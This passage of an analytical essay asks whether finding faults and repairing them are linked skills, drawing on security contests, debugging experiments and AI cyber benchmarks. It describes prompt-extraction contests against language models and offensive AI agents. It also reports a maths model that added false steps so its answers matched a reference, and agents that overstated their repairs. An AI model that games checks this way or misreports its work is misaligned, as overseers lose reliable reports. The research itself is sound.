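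The teams introduced 145 flaws while building and fixed 66 of them before the attacks began. The researchers sorted the remaining 79 by cause.

| Cause of the flaw | Left after building | Exploited by other teams | Fixed after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection missing altogether | 29 | 20 | 13 |
| Security requirement misunderstood | 25 | 17 | 14 |
| Programming mistake | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Total | 79 | 59 | 40 |

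(The paper's text gives 30 fixes in the last phase, but 40 is the number that fits its other totals.)

Programming mistakes were the easiest to find. Attackers usually ran into them while testing for something else. The owners fixed only 13 of the 22 that attackers exploited, apparently because they ran out of time. An attacking team exploited one flaw on the second-to-last day, and it was still there at the end. The owners could have removed it by adding one line that called a function they had already written.

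Misunderstandings were harder to find, because an attacker had to know what the rule should have been and write a test for it. Owners also had trouble seeing them. One team twice edited code containing one without noticing it, then fixed it after another team's attack. After someone demonstrated a misunderstanding, the owners fixed it in 14 of 17 cases. This supports the idea that a finder's report can help people fix a flaw they would not have found themselves.

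Adding a missing protection sometimes required a redesign. The controller let users pass permissions on to others, and when a user lost a permission, everyone who had received it through that user was supposed to lose it too. Teams that had scattered their permission checks through the code would have had to change every check to add this rule. In one case an attacker could exploit such a flaw with two short scripts, while the owner would have had to rewrite the whole permission system to fix it. The attack gives almost no indication of whether its author could have done the rewrite.

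Much of the difference between good and poor defenders arose before any attack. The only team with no flaws at the end of the building phase started its permission checks on the second day and worked on them gradually. Another team wrote most of its checks on the eighth day and introduced 20 flaws that day. Several teams that had not tested their own code properly later tested other teams' code thoroughly, so they had some skill at finding flaws but had not used it when it would have helped them.

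A team could also foresee a threat without working out how to prevent it. In its design document, one team warned that a user might change data without permission, and proposed "keeping a strict record of what users have what rights". It did not decide how to keep that record, and its program failed to check the chain of permissions. The four teams with detailed designs left out only one protection between them. But when a team that planned in detail misunderstood a requirement at the start, it tended to build the misunderstanding into its program.

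Beginners can often name a threat. Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, asked 15 students to think aloud while protecting a simple computer game from cheats. The students raised realistic threats, although only two had taken a security-related course. The researchers chose not to judge whether the defences worked, so the study doesn't show how many of the students who foresaw a threat could also have stopped it.

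Fulton and colleagues do not compare each team's success at attacking with the security of its own program. With 14 teams, such a comparison would have distinguished only a very strong correlation from chance.

### Contests to fool image classifiers

Several machine-learning contests have published rankings for both attack and defense. The older ones concern adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly so that an image classifier (a program that names what a picture shows) gives the wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017 in connection with the machine-learning conference NIPS. Entrants submitted 91 programs to a track for causing any wrong answer, 65 to a track for causing a particular wrong answer, and 107 to a track for classifiers that could resist the attacks.

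The organisers scored an attack by how often it fooled the defences, and a defence by how often it labelled pictures correctly. One team, TSAIL from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks with the same six members. The places below are for the top five defence teams and Sangxia, which came second in both attack tracks. A dash means the team finished outside the top five or did not enter.

| Team | Defence | Attack: any wrong answer | Attack: chosen wrong answer |
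|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| iyswim | 2 | – | – |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | – | 4 |
| erko | 4 | – | – |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 3 | – |
| Sangxia | – | 2 | 2 |

(The attack results list a team called "Stanford & Sun", presumably the same one.)

Three of the top five defenders also reached the top five in an attack track, an overlap that is hard to explain by chance. Eight teams reached the top five in at least one attack track. If all eight had also entered the defence track and success in the two roles were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 0.4 teams, and an overlap of three or more would happen about once in 380 contests.

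Effort is a better explanation for the overlap. The best of the ready-made defences that the organisers supplied came 56th, so about half of the entries did worse than a program anyone could have submitted unchanged. With so many weak entries, the overlap may mostly reflect which teams took the contest seriously. Money for computing would also have helped in every track.

TSAIL's methods suggest that the two tasks also shared some knowledge. Its defence was a program that cleaned up pictures before the classifier saw them, and the team trained it on pictures distorted by a range of known attacks. The team developed its attack for the first track against eight classifiers at once, four of which had already been trained to resist attacks. This is a reason to expect a correlation in this field, where a designer can produce thousands of attacks automatically and train a defence on them. It doesn't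 apply to someone writing permission rules for a browser assistant, who can't build a defence that way.

TSAIL's lead in defence also depends on the scoring method. Its defence classified 95% of the images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the attack that worked best against it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports this worst-case accuracy for each leading team, and TSAIL ranks fourth among the top five defenders by that measure. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a team that had finished 24th. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), that team altered each image at random before passing it to a publicly available classifier.

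The worst result is arguably the better measure of fixing skill, since a real attacker will use whatever attack works. The attackers in this contest had to write their programs without seeing the defences or testing against them. The organisers note that defences which clean up the picture have failed when the attacker knew about them. TSAIL's first place therefore shows only that its defence resisted attackers who had not seen it, and a fix for a deployed system usually has to resist better-informed ones.

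A second contest in 2018, CAAD, used almost the same rules. Alzantot (2018) reports in *CAAD 2018* that his team came first in both attack tracks and third in defence. This is another case of one team doing well in both roles, but it is weaker evidence than the 2017 rankings because it comes from a winner's own report rather than a full table. Entrants could also build on the 2017 programs, which their developers had to publish. That may have helped a strong attacking team produce a good defence without much experience of designing one.

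The Adversarial Vision Challenge, also held in 2018, would have been a better test. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Mohanty and Bethge, 2018) describes a design in which attackers could submit a limited number of pictures to a classifier, see its answers and adjust them. The organisers scored a defence by how much an attacker had to change a picture before the classifier got it wrong. They continually tested the attacks against the five best defences, and the defences against the five best attacks.

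No ranking of the same entrants across the contest's three tracks appears to be public. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning defence, which beat the runner-up by 11% among about 2,000 submissions. *Guessing Smart* (2018) describes the attack that came second in the track where attackers had to make a model give a specific wrong answer, and reports that more than 60 teams took part. Reports from individual winners can't show whether good attackers were also good defenders, because they leave out everyone who did well in one role and badly in the other.

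### Contests to extract secrets from language models

In the 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams first wrote instructions and filters to stop a language model from revealing a secret, then tried to extract the other teams' secrets. Debenedetti and colleagues report that 39 teams submitted 72 defences, of which 44 remained in the contest after a test of whether the model could still do ordinary tasks. The best defence was the one that the fewest attackers broke, and the best attack extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts.

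Two teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, were among the three winners in both attack and defence. If the roles were unrelated and all three winning attackers had also submitted a defence, an overlap of two or more would happen about once in 84 contests. This again suggests a positive correlation, though the same doubt about effort applies. All the defences failed at least once, so winning shows only that a team defended better than the others.

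The winners' methods show how work in one role can help in the other. Hestia put false secrets among the model's instructions. It expected attackers to ask for the first secret, so it labelled one of the false ones "first". WreckTheLine also used false secrets, though it recognised that attackers could learn to ignore them, and its own attack was good at getting past other teams' false secrets. Debenedetti and colleagues say that entrants often assumed, correctly, that other teams had built defences like their own. Building a defence helped them attack, which fits the results from New York and from *Build It, Break It, Fix It*.

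The organisers did not report a correlation, but anyone could calculate one from the data they published, which include all 137,063 attack conversations and the 44 accepted defences, each labelled by team. At most 39 teams can have a score for both roles. A sample of 39 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true r is about 0.44 or more, so the analysis might easily miss a moderate relation between the skills.

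Even a clear result would describe teams, and team size can create a correlation that does not exist among individuals. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of being a strong attacker and, independently, a 20% chance of being a strong defender, so the correlation (r) among individuals is zero. A team of six has a 74% chance of including at least one strong attacker and the same chance of including a strong defender. If half the teams in a contest have six members and the rest have one, and each team does as well at each task as its best member at that task, r among the teams is 0.29. Parker and colleagues found that larger teams discovered more bugs, and there were signs that they also wrote more secure programs, so team size may have a similar effect in real contests.

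A team like TSAIL or Hestia may consist of people who are good at both attacking and defending, or of separate attackers and defenders who work well together. A company could hire the second kind of team without finding anyone who has both skills.

### Individual players in Tensor Trust

Tensor Trust, the game of guarding and raiding virtual bank accounts, avoids this problem because it recorded each account separately. It is also by far the largest of these contests. Chen and colleagues report that, out of 5,329 accounts, 3,244 players attacked others and 4,415 accounts were attacked, so at least 2,330 accounts must have both attacked and been attacked. That would be enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.06.

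The designers released the game's data with the paper *Tensor Trust*, but no published analysis appears to compare players' success at attack with their success at defence. A fair comparison would have to account for differences in the opposition players faced, because players chose which language model guarded their account and the game typically offered them targets with a similar balance to their own.

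Copying is a bigger difficulty, since players could reuse attacks others had made on them. Chen and colleagues found that attacks with a text the player had previously received succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the player was the first to use. Received texts accounted for 23% of the successful attacks in which the model granted access directly. A player could build an excellent attacking record by copying, which takes very little skill at finding failures. An analyst would have to score original attacks separately from copied ones.

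A typical repair only brought a vulnerable account up to about the ordinary level of protection. Before players changed a defence that had failed, attacks of the same family succeeded against it 52% of the time. Afterwards they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 26% for the same kinds of attack against other players' defences.

Many players checked their defences by attacking them. When victims returned within a week of a breach, they tested the same kind of attack on their own defence 42% of the time. Players who also changed the defence usually did so before the test, so the test would have shown whether the change had worked. Chen and colleagues estimated the benefit of repairs from breaches involving players who had typically made more than 400 attacks themselves, so the estimate may not hold for players who rarely attack.

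## Experiments that separate finding a fault from repairing it

A contest entry is a whole defence, so its score reflects planning, effort and familiarity with the task as well as skill at repair. Debugging experiments can separate these. Researchers give people a program with a known fault, then record whether they locate it and whether their changes remove it. Researchers have also told language models where the fault is, so that a model that would not have found it can still try to repair it.

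### Students and short programs

Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues (2008), in *Debugging*, studied 21 students from seven colleges and universities who were taking their second programming course. According to a companion paper by Zander, Simon and colleagues, also called *Debugging*, each student wrote a program for a typical beginners' exercise, then debugged a version with logic errors but no syntax errors.

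The students found 70% of the bugs and fixed 97% of those, or about 68% of all the bugs. Nearly all the bugs they didn't fix were ones they hadn't found.

Fitzgerald and colleagues based their study on experiments that Katz and Anderson published in 1987. The students in those experiments knew the programming language LISP reasonably well, and they too could usually fix a bug once they had located it. Their search method affected which lines they looked at, but once they had settled on a line, it made little difference to whether they judged the line correctly or managed to correct it. Locating and correcting a bug were therefore evidently separate steps.

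These results seem to favour the view that good finders are good fixers, but in a short program, locating the fault often reveals the repair. Suppose a program meant to average ten marks runs its loop eleven times. A student who sees that the loop runs too often only has to change a number. Someone who finds that a browser assistant obeys strangers' instructions still has much more work to do to fix it.

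There is also a statistical problem, because fixing skill hardly varies in the experiment if everyone repairs almost everything they find. These four imaginary students, each given the same ten bugs, have totals close to those in the 2008 study.

| Student | Bugs found | Bugs fixed | Share of found bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| C | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| D | 10 | 9 | 90% |

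The correlation between bugs found and bugs fixed is 0.99, but it arises because students can only fix bugs they have found, so it is not strong evidence that the skills go together. The correlation between the number of bugs a student found and the share of those they fixed is −0.77, but that figure depends entirely on one bug that D couldn't fix. D found bugs that nobody else did, so D may have had the hardest repairs. A fair comparison would give every student the same located bugs to repair.

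### Good programmers who debug badly

Judged by their programming scores, most of the good debuggers in the 2008 study were also good programmers, but some good programmers were unsuccessful at debugging. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students’ Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025) credits Ahmadzadeh and colleagues with a similar finding in 2005. They examined students' compiler errors (the faults that stop a program from running at all) and how the students debugged, and found that many who understood programming well were poor at debugging.

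According to *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging* (Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly, 2023), the good programmers who debugged badly in the 2005 study had not understood the structure of the program. The students blamed their difficulty on someone else having written it. Katz and Anderson also found that students had more trouble locating bugs in other people's code. Red-teamers nearly always work on systems other people built, so a record of building good systems may be a poor predictor of how well someone will find faults in an unfamiliar one.

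As in the New York security class, the pattern is probably one-sided because one task was harder than the other, since fewer students were good at debugging than at programming. The strength of the relation is also very uncertain with a sample of 21. An observed *r* of 0.5 in a group that size is compatible with a true *r* from about 0.09 to 0.77.

Programming skill also differs somewhat from skill at fixing programs, because a person repairing a program has to work within choices somebody else made. A good beginner can write one from scratch without that constraint.

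### Professionals whose patches passed the test

Knowing a bug's cause was much less of a guarantee of a correct repair when the programs were larger and the repairs were checked more strictly. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) gave 27 real bugs to twelve people, eleven of them professional software engineers. The bugs came from two widely used programs, *find* (17,000 lines of code) and *grep* (19,000 lines). For each bug, the participants received a short report and a test that failed because of it, and they had to point out the faulty code, explain the cause and write a patch.

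For each bug, an average of about 85% of the participants gave essentially the same diagnosis. They submitted 290 patches, of which 282 (97%) passed the test. Two researchers then reviewed the patches, rejecting one only if they could give a reason, and accepted 182 (63%).

One of the bugs affected an option in *find* that lists files by age. A minus sign before the number of days selects newer files, a plus sign selects older ones, and no sign selects files of exactly that age. The function that read the sign also moved a pointer past it. When the program called the function again, the pointer was already at the number, so the program behaved as if there were no sign. A correct patch could move the pointer back after the first call or give the function a copy of the pointer.

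Böhme and colleagues describe an incorrect patch that put the pointer back only when the sign was a minus. This fixed searches for newer files but not searches for older ones, although the bug report had mentioned both. A person could write this patch even if they knew exactly which function was at fault.

Of the 108 rejected patches, 22 were incomplete repairs like this one. Another 19 treated a symptom, for example by deleting a check so that it could no longer fail. Seven changed something that should have been left alone, such as an outside library, and the other 60 broke something that had worked before.

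Someone who ran only the supplied tests would have approved all but eight of the 290 patches. A person skilled at finding faults could have exposed some of the incomplete repairs by looking for other ways to trigger the same failure. But more than half of the bad patches harmed the program's ordinary behaviour, which an attacker has little reason to test.

If 85 of every 100 attempts had the right diagnosis and 63 produced a correct patch, then at least 22 had the right diagnosis but a wrong patch, which is about a quarter of the correct diagnoses. This is a rough minimum, and the true share would be higher if some people wrote a correct patch without the right diagnosis.

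Time may explain part of the gap. Böhme and colleagues asked participants to spend about 45 minutes on each bug, and participants reported spending an average of 32 minutes on diagnosis and 16 on the patch. Some may have stopped at the first patch that passed. Employees under a deadline can do the same, but a wrong patch produced this way is evidence of haste as well as limited skill.

The difficulty of diagnosing a bug was also a poor predictor of the size of its repair. Participants rated four bugs as very difficult to diagnose, and three of those needed only a one-line change. The fourth was also very difficult to patch. The original developers' repair had added 80 lines and deleted 30, and only one participant produced a correct patch. Repairing an obscure failure may therefore take almost no skill beyond what was needed to find it, or a great deal more.

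Böhme and colleagues analysed their results by bug, so they don't give a correlation between people's skill at diagnosing bugs and their skill at patching them. Their published data give each participant an anonymous code that stays the same across bugs, so someone could compare each person's diagnoses with their patches. But with twelve participants, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true *r* was about 0.73 or more.

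The twelve were also a highly selected group. Böhme and colleagues invited 89 engineers, but most either never started or dropped out, some after seeing how hard the work was. In an earlier trial, five graduate students who rated themselves advanced or expert in the language produced a total of five patches in a day. People in general must differ far more than the twelve who finished.

Every participant started with a report and a failing test, so the experiment measured how well they diagnosed a failure, not whether they could have discovered it. Diagnosis is the more useful skill to measure for a team that already receives good reports from its red team. Its engineers may agree on the cause and still release a wrong fix more than a third of the time.

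### Telling a language model where its mistake is

A person who has located a fault has also learned something about the program, so it's hard to tell how much knowing the location alone contributes to a repair. A researcher can give a language model the location and nothing else. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) did this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, using 2,186 worked solutions to puzzles. The models they tested are now obsolete, so the scores below are only of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

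Google's PaLM 2 had written step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and completing sequences of brackets. For the first four, at least three people marked the first mistake in each solution, and they almost always agreed. A program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles.

Tyen and colleagues then asked five models to name the step with the first mistake, or to report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. To test correction, they had PaLM 2 keep everything before the marked step, rewrite that step, and continue to a new answer. The model had up to eight attempts to produce a different version of the step. For comparison, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

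| Puzzle | Wrong answers put right, true location | Wrong answers put right, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% |
| Tracking objects | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% |
| Brackets | 18% | 5% |

Knowing the mistake's location helped by 7 to 24 percentage points compared with a random restart. But even with the exact location, the model corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers in every type of puzzle. Random restarts also helped, because those that began before the mistake gave the model another chance at the faulty step.

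The title's contrast between finding and correcting mistakes is also less sharp than it sounds, because one model was best at finding them and another, PaLM 2, corrected them. With the best method overall, PaLM 2 located mistakes only about 25% of the time, which is in the same range as its success at correcting them. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because finding was scored on identifying the exact step and correcting on the final answer.

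In an experiment by Tyen and colleagues, PaLM 2 corrected more mistakes when someone else found them. They conclude that finding mistakes was the main obstacle to models correcting their own work, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The experiment also doesn't show whether models that are better at finding mistakes are better at correcting them. Testing that would require scoring many models on both tasks.

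Some repairs did damage. A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, and when PaLM 2 rewrote the mistaken step, the answer sometimes became wrong. On the puzzles about tracking objects, the procedure put right 43.9% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. Tyen and colleagues work out that a model with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. By the same arithmetic, the procedure does harm once a model is right more than about 87% of the time. (The 6.7% is only three answers out of 45, so the threshold is rough.)

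People who recommend fixes must make the same calculation. Even a crude fix can do more good than harm when a system fails often, but if the system almost always works well, a fix that causes occasional trouble in ordinary use may do more harm than the failure it prevents. A list of failures isn't enough to decide whether a fix is worthwhile, because it leaves out how often the system works.

A person or model looking for mistakes can also raise false alarms. When Tyen and colleagues made models check solutions more thoroughly, the models became considerably worse at recognising solutions with no mistakes. Each extra check was another chance to object to something correct. A test of finding skill that counted only the mistakes found would reward objecting to everything.

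### Repairing a solution before finding the mistake

Debugging experiments usually assume that finding a fault comes before fixing it, but Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tried the opposite order in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*. They gave six models wrong step-by-step solutions to maths problems, 1,002 for school-level problems and 2,077 for harder ones, and asked for the first mistaken step in each.

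Given only the problem and the wrong solution, the best model located 55% of first mistakes in the easier set and 43% in the harder one. Adding a correct reference solution raised the best scores to 64% and 50%. Srivatsa and colleagues then had each model use the reference to rewrite the wrong solution before looking for the mistake, keeping the student's method and changing only what was necessary. The best scores rose slightly, to 65% and 51%, but several weaker models gained more. Llama3-70B, for example, went from 50% to 61% on the easier set.

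Srivatsa and colleagues checked 90 of the rewritten solutions by hand. Most models had produced an accurate correction more than 93% of the time, although none could locate the first mistake in more than 65% of cases. The models could evidently write a correct version without identifying where the original had gone wrong, though having the reference solution made this much easier. A programmer can do something similar by replacing a faulty function with a well-tested library, which is one way for someone who is poor at finding faults to be good at fixing them.

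Trying to repair a solution without first diagnosing the fault can also hide the fault. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained specifically to solve maths problems, often left the mistaken step in place and added false steps later so that the final answer matched the reference. These repairs treated only the symptom, and anyone who checked only the answer would have accepted them. In one case, the model got the faulty step right when given only the problem.

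Qwen located fewer mistakes when it had more help. On the easier set, it located 45% with no reference solution, 30% with one, and 19% after writing its own correction. Its bad corrections had become misleading evidence about the mistakes.

When a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to point to a step later than the one where the misunderstanding began. In the course where students built a smart home controller, misunderstandings were also harder to find than programming mistakes.

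Srivatsa and colleagues also tested whether a model that could solve a problem was more likely to locate the mistake in someone else's solution to it. The relation was weak, with a phi coefficient (the correlation between two yes-or-no results) below 0.2.

They take this as a sign that the ability to solve problems doesn't guarantee the ability to detect mistakes. That conclusion is sound, but the low phi partly reflects how easy some of the problems were. Llama3.1-405B, one of the models, solves 96.8% of the problems in the collection that the easier set came from. If it solved the same share of the easier set and located half of the mistakes, phi could be at most about 0.18, even if it never located a mistake in a problem it had failed to solve. This limit affects the harder set less.

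### Whether practice at one improves the other

All these experiments measure the skills as they stand, which leaves open the question of transfer.

Practice at programming doesn't seem to be enough to make people good at debugging. *Investigating Debugging Processes* (Spörer and Michaeli, 2025) cites a 2008 review which concluded that debugging skills differ from programming skills and need to be taught explicitly. Some good programmers can't debug, which would be less common if beginners picked up debugging just by learning to program. This evidence is about whether skill at building things transfers to finding faults in them, though, and transfer in the other direction could be stronger or weaker.

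Whalley and colleagues describe several experiments in which training in debugging improved students' decisions, their knowledge or the time they spent debugging. The courses included supervised exercises, lessons on strategy and, in one case, debugging logs that students kept. But students in a debugging exercise usually locate a bug and then repair it, so the improvement could come from practice at either step. To test whether skill at locating bugs transfers to repairing them, a study would have to give some students practice only at locating bugs, then test them on repairing bugs whose locations are given.

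Students may also fail to use what they have learned. Whalley and colleagues cite earlier work in which most students who had learned a structured debugging method didn't apply it, even though they were struggling. Similarly, an engineer could learn from red teaming which designs fail, then go back to old design habits when a deadline approaches.

Training a model is easier to control because the experimenter chooses every example. Tyen and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to locate mistakes in four kinds of puzzle and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each kind had served as the test. The small model beat a much larger version that had received only three worked examples in four of the five tests. For instance, it located 34% of mistakes in the bracket puzzles, compared with 11% for the larger model.

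Skill at finding mistakes therefore seemed to transfer between kinds of puzzle, although part of the advantage may come from comparing two different models. Tyen and colleagues did not test whether the trained model had also become better at correcting mistakes. They wanted it to find mistakes and pass their locations to a larger model to correct. In their simulations, correction began to work well once the finder was right about 60–70% of the time, and their small model was less accurate than that.

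In the maths study, LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google had trained to guide students to their mistakes, was the best at locating mistakes when it had no reference solution. Qwen, which its developers had trained to solve problems, was among the weaker models on that test and by far the worst after writing its own corrections. The two models differ in many other ways, so their training may not explain the gap. Testing that would require training two copies of the same model differently.

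### The case for teaching AI agents to hack

A current argument about cyber defence depends on this missing comparison. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) begins by arguing that an AI agent can try thousands of targets cheaply, so criminals can make money even if most attacks fail. They can also go after small systems that were never worth a human expert's time.

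Zhuo and colleagues then argue that measures to prevent misuse won't stop this. Developers can remove dangerous material from training data, train models to refuse, filter their outputs and restrict who may use them. But an attacker with a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can remove the refusals or run it without the filters. Defenders therefore need to use agents to attack their own systems first, so that they can predict and block attacks.

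The proposal is attractive in practice because an attack in a simulated network either works or doesn't, which gives reinforcement learning (training by reward) a clear signal. An attacking agent could also search far more systems than human testers could. The patches that passed their tests but failed review show that repair lacks such a simple signal.

However, Zhuo and colleagues would release only agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults, which is a narrower proposal than their paper's title can suggest. Agents that attack software would stay inside isolated, audited test networks. Developers would turn the records of successful attacks into suggested patches and regression tests, which check that an old fault hasn't returned. They would also use the attacking agents to train or supervise the separate defensive agents.

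This design relies mainly on the attacker passing information to the defender. It could work even if skill at attacking had no correlation with skill at repair, because no single agent needs both. The PaLM 2 experiments support that part of the design, since the model corrected more mistakes when someone else supplied their location.

The same experiments suggest that attack records won't be enough. PaLM 2 failed to correct most wrong answers even when given the location of the error, and experienced engineers wrote incorrect patches for bugs whose causes they mostly agreed on. More than half of the incorrect patches broke something that had worked. A regression test based on an attack would miss such damage because it checks only whether the attack still succeeds. Zhuo and colleagues note that existing tests of AI patching include few checks of ordinary use. Repair agents would need many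 more such checks, and attacking agents are not an obvious source of them.

The position paper reports no experiment of its own. It supports its view of current abilities with the best scores on separate tests of attack and repair, which can't show whether training in one improves the other. It also answers three objections: that hacking is hard to teach and to keep in responsible hands, that criminals may be slow to adopt AI agents, and that progress in AI may stall. A more direct objection would be that spending the same effort on practising repair might produce a better defender.

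An experiment could test whether practice at finding faults improves repair by training copies of one model with the same amount of computing for each. One copy would practise only repair. Another would divide its time between attack and repair. A third would practise only repair but receive reports from a separate attacking agent, whose computing would count towards that copy's total. Each copy would then repair unfamiliar software. New attackers would test the fixes, and other checks would test whether the software still worked in ordinary use.

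If the copy that practised both did better than the other two, that would be good evidence of transfer. If the copy with the reports did as well as the one that practised both, defenders would need attackers' findings but not their skills. The copy that practised only repair might instead do best, because it would have more time to learn what a change will break.

Self-play, in which one model alternates between attacker and defender and learns from both roles, would need the same care. It gives the defender a constant supply of new attacks aimed at its current weaknesses. A defender trained this way could easily beat one trained on a fixed list of old attacks, even if playing the attacker taught it nothing. The right comparison is with a defender that faces equally fresh attacks from a separate model.

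The result would affect safety as well as performance. An agent that can both attack and repair is more dangerous than a repair-only agent if someone steals it or turns it against its owner. If a repair-only agent given good fault reports does just as well, there is little reason to release the more dangerous one.

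## AI systems scored on both attacking and repairing software

Researchers have tested AI systems on attacking and repairing the same flaws, which they have not yet done with a large group of people. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* reports scores on both tasks for seven agent systems, each an AI model together with the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. The correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published table, is about −0.19. With only seven systems, that is compatible with almost any true relation between the skills. Other tests of this kind have the same weakness, but the reasons their results vary are informative.

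### One flaw, two scores

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built paired tasks from 40 flaws that companies had paid rewards for. One flaw, in the AI developer platform Lunary, let a logged-in user delete another organisation's project because the code never checked whether the user had permission.

In the attack task, the agent receives a description of the flaw, one user's login and the identifier of a project that belongs to someone else. After the attack, a program checks the database to see whether the project is gone. It then repeats the attack on a repaired copy of Lunary, where the attack has to fail, because an attack that still works may have used some other flaw.

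In the repair task, the agent edits Lunary's code. One successful agent added a condition that limited the deletion command to projects belonging to the user's own organisation. The evaluator restarts Lunary, tests whether people can still register, log in and manage projects, and runs the organisers' exploit. The repair counts if those functions work and the exploit fails.

The agent in the attack task already knows the flaw, so the task measures skill at exploiting flaws, which is only part of skill at finding them. BountyBench therefore has a third task, in which the agent gets the code and the running system and has to discover a flaw itself.

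Other benchmarks check repairs more strictly. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes four checks. The patched project has to build, and each exploit has to fail ten times in a row, since some flaws appear only occasionally. The project then has to pass its own tests, and finally the test the original developers added with their fix.

The criteria for a successful defence can decide whether a system looks better at attack or at defence. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used one model, Claude Sonnet 4, for both roles in 23 matches between teams with identical machines. The defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of the 46 team entries, while the attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3%. The defenders both patched a flaw and kept the service available throughout in 23.9%.

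### Seven systems and unpublished flaws

Most benchmarks use published flaws, so a model may have seen the official fix in training. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* avoided this by using five programs with no published solutions. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a variant of a protocol that they had constructed. Each system attacked and repaired the programs, with and without hints about where in the code to look. Scores ran from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and a repair also had to keep the program working.

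| Agent system (software / model) | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code / Opus 5 | 0.600 | 0.217 |
| OpenCode / GLM-5.3 | 0.593 | 0.315 |
| OpenCode / Qwen3.8 Max | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| OpenCode / Kimi K3 | 0.519 | 0.130 |
| Codex / GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| Codex / Daybreak Blue | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| OpenCode / Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.044 | 0.217 |

(Daybreak Blue is a developer's programme that gives access to a model for cybersecurity work.)

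Across the seven entrants, the correlation between attack and repair scores was r = −0.19, with a 95% interval from about −0.82 to 0.66. GLM-5.3 was the best at repair and second at attack, and leaving it out changes r to −0.55. Qwen3.8 Max earned nothing for repair but came third at attack, and leaving out only that system changes r to 0.12. A study with seven entrants has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true r is about 0.89 or more.

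The differences in repair scores also come from only three of the five programs, because no system earned any repair credit on the other two. The attack scores fall into two clusters, and r mostly reflects the difference between their average repair scores, which were 0.17 for the four strong attackers and 0.22 for the three weak ones. The researchers had also chosen systems that did well on earlier security tests, so a restricted range of skill may have affected the result.

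The same study also tested three systems on attacking and repairing 209 published memory flaws, with the same crash report provided for both tasks. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of the flaws and repaired 178, the most of the three on both tasks. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, running in the same software, exploited 161 and repaired 175, so the newer model was much better at attack but only slightly better at repair.

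Of the 209 flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120, so it exploited at least 47 that it did not repair. In 20 of the 209, the program kept using memory it had already released. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 of these and repaired 11. An attacker only has to make the program use the released memory once, but a repairer has to work out which part of the program should release it and when. The repair figures may overstate its skill at repair, because a patch only had to compile and stop the exploit.

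In a further experiment, agents took turns attacking and defending the five programs. The researchers examined 524 intervals in the defenders' work in which the original exploit had stopped working and the code stayed the same between tests. A different exploit succeeded in 92 of them (18%). Some intervals were from unfinished work and many came from the same sessions, so 18% is not an estimate of how often a finished patch fails.

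In the rounds where a defender submitted code changes, an attacker who could read those changes won 115 of 117. That figure overstates how many patches the attackers beat, because a patch that broke the program also counted as an attacker win.

The agents also often overrated their own repairs. An audit of sampled records included 12 scored repairs of unpublished flaws that an agent had reported as complete. Nine of them earned less than full marks.

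### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest to score both tasks was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025. Systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching open-source projects for flaws and patching them without human help. The organisers wrote most of the 63 target vulnerabilities themselves to keep them out of the models' training data. A working exploit earned one or two points, depending on how early the system submitted it, and a patch earned three to six.

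Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, break down each team's points using the organisers' records.

| Team | Discovery points | Patch points |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 |

Across the seven teams, the correlation between discovery and patch scores is 0.62. Lacrosse scored low on both because the machine that scheduled its system's work ran out of memory and the system never recovered. This raises the correlation, which is 0.38 without Lacrosse. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second for discovery but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how its system submitted patches. Without either team, the correlation is 0.95.

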